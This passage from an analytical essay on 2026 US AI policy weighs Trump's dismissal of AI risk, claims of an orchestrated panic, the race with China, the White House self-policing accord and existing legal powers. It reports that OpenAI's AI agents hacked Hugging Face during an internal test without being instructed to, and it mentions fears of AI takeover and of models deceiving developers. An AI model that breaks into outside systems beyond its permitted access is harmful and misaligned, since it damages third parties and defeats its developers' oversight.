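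That suspicion is reasonable, and Karpf raised a similar one from a different political perspective, but it contradicts Trump's version. Rules that let Anthropic dominate the industry would not bankrupt the company. If its executives really were asking for rules that would destroy it, self-interest could not explain the request, and sincere fear would be a more natural explanation.

The executives' requests were fairly moderate. OpenAI asked for testing, outside assessment and incident reporting, and Amodei said that progress would still seem fast. The bill that could destroy a company is the Sanders–Casar bill, which includes a "corporate death penalty" that the executives had not asked for. Trump's argument depends heavily on the words "if strongly implemented". He may have feared that modest rules would grow into ruinous ones once a regulator existed, which is a common conservative worry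 and a better argument than the one he made.

AI-related stocks slipped on the morning of 14 September, which gave Trump's case a little support. The ABC News report attributed the drop to the prospect of a slower buildout and weaker demand for chips and construction materials, so investors seem to have agreed that slowing down would cost money. But the report gave no figures for the drop, and a fall in share prices on one morning is far less serious than bankruptcy.

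The drop also counts slightly against the idea that talk of doom is a way of raising AI companies' value, because that day it apparently lowered the value of companies that supply the industry. Anthropic had not yet gone public, so it had no share price to show how investors felt about it.

### A strong president as the guardrail

Trump's last claim was that he himself was enough protection. He cited his administration's actions toward Anthropic and wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. The extent of those powers is a legal question. The political argument for relying on them is that a president can act within days, while Congress had spent years without producing a federal framework. A president can also respond to new developments, whereas a rule written in 2026 might be out of date by 2027.

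ABC News traced this attitude to Trump's 2016 slogan, "I alone can fix it". Its weakness is that the protection depends on one person's judgment and lasts only while that person is in office. Trump's term ends in January 2029 and Coxon's warning was about the end of the decade, so even someone who trusted Trump completely would also have to trust his successor.

The claim that the administration stopped Amodei is also hard to reconcile with the word "hoax". If nothing bad could come from AI, the administration would have had nothing to stop him from doing. Perhaps Trump believes in ordinary dangers, such as hacking or disloyal companies, but not in an AI takeover of the world. That view would be coherent, and the ordinary dangers would be enough to justify a kill switch or a testing program.

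### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Before Trump suggested that the alarm was organized, David Sacks, his AI adviser and a co-host of the *All-In* podcast, had blamed it on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. "Doomer" is slang for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. In the week Coxon resigned, Sacks and his co-hosts suggested that the reaction was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, according to Basu. They connected it to the election season and the growing threat from open-source AI.

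Anthropic and OpenAI make money by charging for access to models that they keep on their own computers. Other developers release open-source models that anyone can download and run, and as these improve, customers have less reason to pay. Strict safety rules could hurt open-source models more, because a developer can't recall a model or cut off its users once people have copies. The leading companies would therefore have a commercial motive for frightening the public. Democrats would have a political motive, with an election approaching and data centers already unpopular.

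Some facts support this. A small number of wealthy donors fund much of the work on AI safety, and former Biden officials have gone to work at Anthropic. Groups that worry about AI coordinate, as 20 organizations did in their letter to Thune and Schumer. But this kind of industrial complex is hard to tell apart from an ordinary political movement. AI companies and investors also fund campaigns, hire former officials and coordinate their lobbying, and Sacks is himself a venture capitalist.

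To show that the alarm was manufactured, Sacks would need evidence that people were saying things they did not believe, or that someone had arranged for them to speak. Basu's account of the theory cites motives and timing, but no payments, messages or instructions.

Trump and his allies also disagreed about who was behind the panic. He accused Democrats of stoking it and wrote that only China was happy about it, while in Sacks's theory American companies gain from it. Some Republicans in Congress thought the companies were after money (Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'*, 2026). These accounts could be combined into a single plot, but each added group makes it less likely that everyone involved would have kept quiet.

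### The timing of the resignation

Stauffer (2026) pointed out in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, published on the conservative site Legal Insurrection, that the warnings coincided with a push for new regulations. Sanders and Casar had announced their bill five days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules the day after, and the Senate was about to return from recess.

This would be stronger evidence if such coincidences were rare. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, and AI companies had been asking for various rules for years, so a researcher resigning in almost any week of 2026 would have done so close to some proposal. The election also explains less than it seems to. Coxon's posts spread widely in September partly because voters were angry about data centers, which they would have been even if he hadn't resigned.

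OpenAI's request is the most suspicious item because it came only a day later. OpenAI might well have brought the announcement forward opportunistically, since the subject was in the news and the company was also under pressure over the July attack. It would be odd for OpenAI to have helped plan the resignation, because Coxon accused it of not taking the stakes seriously and was kinder about its main competitor.

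### Coxon's motives

Conservative writers also looked into Coxon himself. Two days after he resigned, Bolt (2026) wrote in the headline of *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* that the story "Just Got a Lot More Complicated". Any contacts Coxon had with campaigners, journalists or politicians would prove little by themselves, because someone who wants a warning to be heard will usually plan how to publish it and ask for help. The contacts would matter if somebody had paid him or written his posts, or if he had hidden an interest in the outcome.

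Coxon's finances don't fit a scheme to make money very well, because he gave up his Anthropic stock by leaving when he did. Stauffer wrote that Coxon had been at Anthropic for six weeks, not the four months given elsewhere, but he would have lost the stock in either case. People don't often give up shares in one of the world's most valuable startups for a publicity stunt, though someone with strong beliefs or a taste for fame might.

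Coxon's remaining shares in OpenAI are harder to interpret. He could profit from his warning if it makes AI look powerful and raises the company's value, but he would lose money if it leads to the rules that Trump called ruinous. Critics can't make both arguments at once, and Coxon probably couldn't have known which effect would be larger.

Coxon's statements are better evidence of his sincerity than what he owned. He accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, which someone secretly promoting the company would hardly do. But he did not accuse it of hiding something terrible, as a paid critic presumably would have. His slightly untidy mix of praise and blame sounds sincere, though that doesn't make his forecast right.

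### Warnings from before the election season

Hubinger and Marks agreed with Coxon while they still worked at Anthropic, so the alarm can't be attributed to one unhappy former employee. Their statements are unlikely to be advertising, because few customers or investors would find Hubinger's admission about the missing alignment plan reassuring. A cynic could still suspect that motive, since both may own stock that rises when people think AI is powerful.

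The warnings also predate the midterm campaign by years. Amodei was asking for regulation by 2023. That year, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and about 1,300 others signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, according to Information Age. The AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers dates from 2022, before most Americans had heard of ChatGPT, and many respondents had no stake in OpenAI or Anthropic.

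Musk's conduct does support the skeptics' case. A few months after he signed the letter calling for a pause, he announced his own AI company, which looks a lot like asking competitors to stop while he caught up. Executives can be sincere about a danger and still act in their own interest, so the public has good reason to check their proposals for hidden advantages.

Other evidence gave people a reason to worry that did not depend on Coxon's honesty, although it does not establish that AI will kill anyone. OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, an outside company with no obvious reason to help OpenAI frighten people, and OpenAI's disclosure of the attack led to a Senate investigation of OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic also halted some of their testing and training over the summer, which puts a company at a disadvantage in a race. Coxon told WPLG that the scariest possibility was AI making itself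 more intelligent, and in November METR, an outside evaluator, found faster progress at Anthropic.

Most likely, something frightening happened in July, the fear was real, and companies and politicians then used the situation for their own purposes. Sacks is right about some of those purposes, but he has not shown that they caused the fear.

### Disagreement among Republicans

Several Republicans rejected Trump's use of the word "hoax". Senator Thom Tillis was one of them, according to Roll Call, but he wanted regulation to start with the industry. He proposed "a kind of Manhattan Project" in which companies would work out how to regulate themselves and what penalties they needed, after which Congress could "codify some of them". In 2025 Tillis had been the only senator to vote for keeping the moratorium on state AI laws, so he was not eager for regulation. He was also retiring, which made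 it less politically risky for him to contradict the president.

Thune's disagreement mattered more, since he controls the Senate floor. On the day of Trump's posts, he said that "Congress has a job to do" and that guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me". Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026) reported in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* that Thune's bill with Klobuchar would make frontier developers guard against catastrophic risks and submit to federal oversight. But he also asked for a "light touch" and said that some people always talk about the worst case. He and Trump agreed about the race with China and the benefits of AI, but disagreed about whether a serious risk remained once exaggerated claims were set aside.

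By 18 September, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers had told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously (Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk*, 2026). That is a lot for a party that seldom contradicts Trump, but it is a small share of the Republicans in Congress, and their concern does not mean they would vote for a bill.

Vice President JD Vance and Speaker Johnson backed Trump, according to Stan. Johnson told CNN that an emergency session to regulate AI would mean losing the race to China, although he conceded to reporters that "we may need to do something". He had said on a podcast that he had never used an AI chatbot.

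Raw Story found that the Republicans who saw the warnings as a grab for money trusted the technology but distrusted the largest AI companies. That distrust limited their usefulness to Trump, because someone who thinks that Altman and Amodei would lie to the country for profit has little reason to let them test their own models in private.

### Whether Trump softened

Thune thought Trump might still change his mind. On 23 September he said the president was "not really dug in" against guardrails (Kight 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). Trump's remarks in Ireland fit that view, as did his dinner with Amodei on 27 September, less than two weeks after the line about the "perfect little angel". Thune also had an interest in portraying Trump as persuadable, because he was trying to gather votes for a bill that Trump could veto.

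Trump's public statements barely changed. On 21 September he mocked the idea of robots attacking people and attributed the warnings to "the same people" who had predicted mass death before (Raw Story, 2026, *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas*). He also said that day that AI would be bigger than the internet and that he would not stifle it (Bolt, 2026, *President Trump Says AI Will Be Bigger Than the Internet*). He still opposed a slowdown after the dinner, arguing that strict rules could let China overtake the United States (Kitson, 2026, *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development*).

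On 8 October Trump posted that the White House considered anyone who said "Artificial Intelligence" instead of "Super Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY" (De La Garza, 2026, *Trump declares new 'enemy' of the White House*). He gave no explanation and may have been joking. The new name is confusing because Sanders and Casar were trying to ban superintelligence, while Trump was using almost the same word for ordinary chatbots.

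Three days after his party lost the midterm elections on 3 November, Trump was still praising the "riches" AI would bring, despite growing local opposition to it, as Porter (2026) reported in *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to 'Foolish' Leaders*.

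## Would slowing down give China the lead?

House Speaker Mike Johnson made a more specific case against a pause than Trump did. On 13 September he told CNN that Congress should not impose "some sort of emergency moratorium", because "China will overlap [evidently meaning overtake] us" (*Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*, 2026). Two days later he said the country would "lose our edge to China", with "serious national security implications for every American family", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). Representative Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, had described AI as a race against China in July, before Coxon resigned, in *Trump sees the China threat* (Babin, 2026).

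Johnson was warning about a moratorium, though Murphy (2026), in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, took him to be warning against regulation in general. A testing requirement or a kill switch would take a company some time and money but wouldn't stop it from training its next model. The argument about China therefore applies mainly to the Sanders–Casar bill, and to a lesser extent to Amodei's slower pace.

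The United States would lose its lead by pausing only if China kept going and could catch up before the pause ended. Even then, the loss would matter only if the lead determines an important outcome.

### Whether China would keep going

Hours before he met China's president, Xi Jinping, at the White House on 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". He added, "That is China's position also."

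Xi's words that day don't fit this very well. In public, he said the two countries had a responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control" (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). In the private talks, according to the Chinese foreign ministry, he proposed more dialogue on AI and joint work to prevent its "misuse and abuse" (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). The ministry also reported Trump as saying that the two countries should "strengthen cooperation on AI". But on 26 September Trump told reporters, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Either the ministry made his remarks sound more cooperative than they were, or he says different things to different audiences.

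Trump was right that China had not offered to slow down. The AI remarks in Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026) cover cooperation and human control, but not speed. *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) describes both leaders as rebuffing calls for a slowdown.

Beijing had also reacted angrily to Amodei's essay. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). But Amodei had called a Chinese lead a "grave danger" and asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China, so the reply doesn't show how Beijing would respond to an offer of equal limits. Some Chinese officials take the risks of AI seriously. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's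 main intelligence agency, had recently called for faster work on a system to manage them.

The summit produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's new term for AI, and a communication channel for AI incidents. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the dialogue was due to meet again by November, and it wasn't clear what would count as an incident. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) listed technology competition among the questions the leaders left unresolved.

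Johnson's assumption is a fair description of what China was doing in September. Nobody had tested whether it would hold if the United States offered to slow down too, because Trump went into the talks saying he wanted nothing to change.

### How long the lead is

The most recent estimate is from 3 December. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how much earlier a publicly available proprietary model reached the same score on a common index as an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. By December the leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, was at 368.

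The gap had been only 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. It grew by 29 days after that because the figure rises by one each day until a better Chinese model appears, not because China lost ground.

Other estimates are slightly longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cited an average gap of about four months from the research group Epoch AI, and estimated 4.4 months itself using METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Both figures measure how far open models trail closed ones, which is a reasonable substitute for the gap between China and the United States because China leads in open models. Raschka found that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the leading closed models.

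All these figures could be wrong in the same direction, because they cover only public models. Raschka pointed out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and in September OpenAI was already training a model much stronger than its best public one. Chinese companies may hold models back too. The tests are also a problem. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argued that it is a mistake to judge models from different years on a single set of benchmarks, since "every benchmark is a product of a particular era".

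A public lead of three or four months fits Johnson's view better than Trump's. If the United States were leading "by a lot", it could pause briefly without losing that lead.

### How much China depends on American technology

Chinese developers make some of their progress by distilling American models, which means training a weaker "student" model on answers from a stronger "teacher". Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026).

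In one of the projects, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. They used another OpenAI model to translate the answers, compiled 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to train a model made by the Chinese technology company Alibaba. They paid for each American answer once and could reuse it as often as they liked. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this is attractive to a developer without enough chips.

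Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The official had a reason to portray China's progress as copying, and the other two may have had a reason to play down distillation. AsiaOne noted that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

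In July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They told American officials they were open to acting against it where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments.

Chinese companies also depend on chips that are subject to American export controls. China has long complained that these controls hold its companies back, and on 16 November Washington said it would tighten them. The controls would presumably stay in place during a pause, which would limit how fast China could advance. But distillation partly gets around them, because the American company has already used the computing power needed to produce the answers.

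### A six-month American pause

A rough calculation shows how much the dispute over distillation matters. It assumes that:

- The United States starts three months ahead, which is Raschka's 93 days rounded.
- Both countries normally improve at the same speed, so "a month" below means a month of progress at that speed.
- American developers make no progress for six months, while China doesn't pause and its chip supply doesn't change.
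- Where China is partly dependent, half of its progress comes from American models. The half is purely for illustration.

If Chinese progress is independent, China draws level after three months and spends the other three moving ahead.

If China's progress depends partly on American models, it could keep learning from those already on sale and would still catch up in three months. After that it would have nothing better to copy and would continue at half speed, gaining a lead of a month and a half. If American companies managed to cut off access on the first day, China would move at half speed throughout and finish level with the United States.

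| Chinese progress | Who leads after six months | Improvement in the world's best model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | China, by 3 months | 3 months |
| Half dependent, access continues | China, by 1.5 months | 1.5 months |
| Half dependent, access ends | Nobody | None |

Without a pause, the world's best model would have made six months of progress. So if China's progress doesn't depend on American models, a six-month American pause delays the most dangerous systems by only three months and gives up the US lead. If China's progress partly depends on them, the pause gives up less of the lead and delays those systems for longer. The US official's claim about distillation, if right, therefore strengthens the case for a pause, although officials usually raise distillation as a reason for alarm about China.

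The results depend on the starting gap. If unreleased models put the United States six months ahead, the two countries would end up level even with China fully independent. Going at half speed for six months, which is closer to what Amodei wanted, would also use up exactly a three-month lead. The Sanders–Casar pause has no fixed end, and if China is independent, each extra month would reduce the US lead by another month. The calculation ignores the possibility that the United States might regain some of this lead afterwards if its developers had more chips.

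### Whether the lead decides the outcome

Johnson's appeal to national security has some basis. Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents and found that Chinese military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defense systems (AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). A government that uses AI in weapons or cyberattacks would benefit from having the better model. But the finding also suggests that releasing a public model first doesn't keep its abilities from a rival for long.

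A three-month lead would be decisive only if it grew or if something decisive could happen in that time. It could grow if AI takes over more of AI research, but the gap between publicly released models showed little sign of this. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that alarmed investors in January 2025, was 130 days behind American models at release. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. Three models are a small sample, and distillation may explain some of the catching up, but so far the American lead seems to have shrunk.

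Another reply is that winning the race to build an AI system nobody can control would be worth very little, because the system would harm the country that built it along with everyone else. If the swarm of agents that Amodei fears took over the internet, it would take over the American part too.

This reply is right about the prize, but it doesn't justify a pause by one country. If Chinese developers built the same system a few months later, Americans would face nearly the same danger and have less influence over it. For an American pause to help, the extra months would have to produce something useful, such as safety methods that Chinese developers would also adopt, or an agreement.

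### Slowing down together

ABC News reported that Altman thought the benefits of slower progress would outweigh the drawbacks, and that he wanted the government to help with international coordination. Amodei likewise wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China".

But Amodei also wanted Washington to stop selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centers abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. These controls could make a slowdown less risky. If they stretched the American lead from three months to six, the United States could pause for six months and at worst end up level with China. Beijing, though, is less likely to cooperate with someone who is trying to hold it back.

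Congress could avoid Johnson's objection by passing a limit that applied to American companies for only as long as China accepted and kept to the same one. The Sanders–Casar bill would instead begin its pause in the United States whatever other countries did. Johnson rejected a transnational agency, but he told reporters that Trump and Xi needed to "keep tabs and make commitments to one another". Trump was less open to a deal, telling the United Nations on 22 September that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI.

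A joint pause would require checking that China complies, and the tools for that are not ready. If both countries stopped for six months, the United States would also still be three months ahead at the end. That is a good deal for Washington, but China would be agreeing to stay in second place. Xi would probably want something in return, most likely looser chip controls, which would help China catch up once the pause was over.

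### What evidence would settle it

The simplest way for Washington to test China's intentions is to propose a specific limit, with inspections in both countries. If China refused, Johnson's first assumption would look much stronger. The new dialogue would be a natural place to make the offer.

The next few Chinese releases should give some evidence of whether China depends on American chips and models. If it does, it should fall further behind, provided that Washington enforces the tighter chip controls and American companies get better at blocking distillation. Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived two months behind. A six-month gap for a new flagship would support the US official's view, and another two-month gap would count against it. It would be harder to tell whether chips or distillation had made the difference, because both restrictions would be tightening at once.

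American companies could help the government measure the private lead now by sharing test results for their unreleased models, though officials would still need intelligence on China's unreleased models. Repeating the comparison every few months would also show whether the lead grows as AI does more of the research, which matters more to Johnson's case than whether the lead is three or four months today.

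## Are company self-regulation and existing government powers enough?

Johnson and Trump both rejected a pause and pointed to other ways to stop a dangerous model. Johnson said the companies could do it themselves. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said on 15 September, according to Roll Call, adding that they should slow down if they wanted to. Trump said the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over them.

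There is a reasonable case for Johnson's view. The companies know their models far better than any regulator, and they can change a testing procedure in days. They have also shown that they can stop, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with some of their work over the summer. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Altman said the next day that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

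But a company that polices itself can also overrule its own staff. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored employees' concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face attack. In company emails, executives asked for faster testing, which then went ahead without proper security checks. The emails suggest that OpenAI had already cut corners, as Coxon predicted companies racing each other would.

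### Why companies can't easily slow down together

Suppose two equally advanced companies both think a six-month delay would be wise. Neither loses ground if both wait, but a company that waits alone loses customers, investors and probably some of its best researchers. Each may be willing to wait as long as the other does, but neither can check what the other is doing in its data centers, so both keep going. Coordinating is harder with five or six companies, because a single holdout can undo the agreement.

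An open agreement might solve this, but antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict competition. Companies can usually agree on safety standards without breaking the law, but a shared promise to release weaker models or delay releases is much riskier. The Justice Department can announce in advance that it won't challenge a particular arrangement, but that doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. The companies would therefore need some help from the government to follow Johnson's advice.

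### The White House meeting

On 15 September Johnson also said that he and Trump "are summoning" AI leaders to the White House, possibly within a week. The meeting took place on 29 September, and Trump signed an accord there with Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Huang of Nvidia, and Musk, whose xAI was by then part of SpaceX.

The accord's title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company promised to:

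- run internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and give the responsible staff enough authority to keep models from hacking other systems;
- work with an independent outside auditor, who would assess whether the controls were effective;
- set up a committee of its board of directors to review the reports of the internal and external auditors.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Johnson described it as a statement of voluntary principles. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump also predicted the companies were "really going to be policing each other". But the auditors' findings go to a company's own board, so its rivals would have little information for policing it. The accord also does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Amodei signed it but said afterwards that the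 way to address the risks was "still under discussion".

The companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) still called the accord "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but noted that it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was more skeptical of trusting companies to police themselves and cited the summer's hacks. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said that only liability, regulation and a change in "the race dynamics" would reduce the harm.

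The accord's design closely resembles the rules that Congress imposed on public companies' accounting in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron had an outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, but Andersen earned about as much from advising Enron as from auditing it. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act therefore required internal controls, an outside audit and an independent board committee, much as the accord does. It also created a regulator to inspect the auditors and made it a crime for executives to certify accounts they knew were false. The accord has no equivalent of these last two measures, which were the ones that made cheating dangerous.

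The promises might still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, and it has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. A company that advertised safety audits but never carried them out could face a similar case. Duball noted, however, that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the commission.

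A few days later, Trump put the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, on a new "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the government's head of personnel among the other members. Clayton said the group would have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and what the federal government should be responsible for, according to Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). That put the deadline around the end of January 2027, after the end of the existing Congress.

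Trump did not present the accord as a step towards regulation. Earlier on the day of the meeting, he had promised not to support "guardrails" or other restrictions, while Vance praised working with the companies rather than regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. But the text that Trump signed allows for later regulation: over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

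### Industry standards first, then law

Senator Tillis had proposed much the same sequence two weeks earlier, with his "Manhattan Project" of industry standards that Congress could later turn into law.

The American nuclear industry offers some support for this approach. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and compares their performance. Utilities have good reason to care about each other's safety, because one bad accident could turn the public against all of them. AI companies are in a similar position after the summer's attacks. But the nuclear institute works alongside a federal regulator that can shut a plant down, so a utility that ignores its peers may face government action. Tillis's plan would have no such regulator until Congress acted.

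Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". If Congress did follow up, it could build on rules that companies had already tried, and they could hardly complain that their own standards were unworkable. But companies might write standards they already met, or cite the accord as a reason for Congress to wait. Johnson was already pessimistic about legislation, saying that new technology had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of an earlier House task force on AI and that consensus was "elusive". If a plan goes out of date that quickly, Congress may do better to give an agency the power to update the rules than to wait for a final version.

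Hawley's position falls between Tillis's and the calls for a strong regulator. His bill, S. 2938, would make the administration's informal testing a legal duty, "so we know that it's going to be done going forward". The main benefit would be reliability, because a company could not drop out when the tests became inconvenient and a new president could not simply end them.

Senator Cantwell told the Senate that lawmakers had to stop "saying the industry can do what it wants". The independent testing she demanded would fill a gap in the accord, which calls the outside auditor independent but has the company hire it. If the company can also replace an auditor it finds too strict, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. A government tester, or a private one that the government licensed and assigned, would have less to lose by reporting bad news. But independent testers may lack the necessary skill.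 Trump was right when he told reporters that it was hard for outsiders "to get into these models" because they are so complex, and the best-qualified testers often work for the companies or hope to.

### What the June order lets the government do

Some of the testing Hawley had in mind probably came from the executive order Trump signed on 2 June. It gave the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Models above a threshold would count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a framework for developers to voluntarily give the government access to these models for 30 days before release.

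The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described voluntary testing under Trump's executive order as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. Officials could look for dangerous hacking abilities, warn the company and perhaps start protecting government systems before the model came out, but they could not forbid the release. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that the order contains no compulsory licensing, clearance or permits. A company can refuse to take part, or submit one model for testing and withhold the next.

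The program may be less voluntary than it looks. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) raised the possibility that officials would use the review to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions, and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* suggested that taking part might become an industry norm. A developer that sells to the government, or fears export controls, would hesitate to refuse. This pressure might make most companies cooperate, but it would depend on the officials in charge and could disappear when they left.

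Two other limits are more serious for anyone worried about loss of control. The classified test covers hacking ability, so a model could pass it and still be good at deceiving its developers or helping someone make a biological weapon. The review also takes place shortly before release. The July attack on Hugging Face came from an internal OpenAI test, so it could have happened even if the company had followed the framework.

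The order's history also suggests that presidential action is unreliable. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects". Mitchell wrote that Trump reportedly changed his mind after calls from technology leaders and from Sacks, by then his former AI czar. If those calls led him to weaken the order, further lobbying could lead him to withdraw it.

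### How much criminal and regulatory power Trump has

The June order also told the attorney general to give priority to cases against people who use AI to break into or damage computers, as Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) explained. The order created no new crime. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly covers people who intentionally get into a computer without permission, such as a thief who tells an AI agent to rob a bank.

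It fits the July attack much less well. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, so prosecutors would struggle to prove that a person at OpenAI intended it. Extreme carelessness alone would not be enough. Hawley and Murphy's bill to make developers liable for hacking by their agents would be largely unnecessary if existing law clearly covered such cases.

Civil law may go further. Duball described a class action against OpenAI over the attack, in which Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and a private law firm argue that the company broke a California computer fraud law and is responsible even if its agents acted on their own. If they win, companies will have a strong reason to secure their tests. But a private lawsuit isn't one of the powers Trump was claiming, and nobody yet knows how courts will treat these cases. In its share sale prospectus,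 Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws applied to harm from chatbots.

No federal agency licenses frontier models, and no general federal law requires developers to report dangerous test results. Biden's 2023 order had required such reports under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. Trump revoked the order, giving up the kind of regulatory power he later said was sufficient.

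### What the administration did to Anthropic

Trump's best evidence was his administration's actions against Anthropic. The two that ABC News mentioned, the Pentagon's security-risk label and the temporary ban on one model, had different causes and legal grounds.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about a contract. Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on military use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. In February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". That label comes from government purchasing laws that let officials exclude a supplier from certain contracts. Congress passed those laws mainly to stop hostile countries from sabotaging equipment the government buys.

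Anthropic sued, and in March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the government's actions. She found that the government had probably punished the company for criticizing it in public, which would violate the First Amendment. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation, made under a second purchasing law, while it considered the case.

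The temporary ban in June relied on export controls, which the Commerce Department administers under a 2018 law. Giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export, so the controls can affect a company's own staff as well as its customers abroad. Congress exempted most of these decisions from the usual court review, which makes them hard to challenge. The ban ended, and Anthropic later released newer models.

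These episodes show that Trump was right on one point, that the government can hurt an AI company badly and quickly without a new law. Executives who remember them might well be more careful.

They are much weaker evidence that existing powers make AI safe. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic asked for tighter limits on AI, and the government punished it for refusing to drop them. Losing a government contract also doesn't stop a company from training a dangerous model for other customers. Export controls can stop a release, but they exist to keep technology from foreigners. Officials also have to know a model is dangerous before they can use these controls, and without a duty to report, the company might not tell them in time.

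These powers also come without a safety standard. A company can't tell in advance what would lead Commerce to block its model, and a president could use the powers against a company he disliked. People who fear overregulation have as much reason to object to this as people who fear AI. A law that defined the danger and gave the company a hearing would restrain both the government and the company.

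### What state laws already require

While Trump and Johnson talked about voluntary promises, three large states had made some of them compulsory:

- **California's SB 53** has applied since January 2026. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect employees who report serious dangers.
- **New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A first violation can cost up to $1 million.
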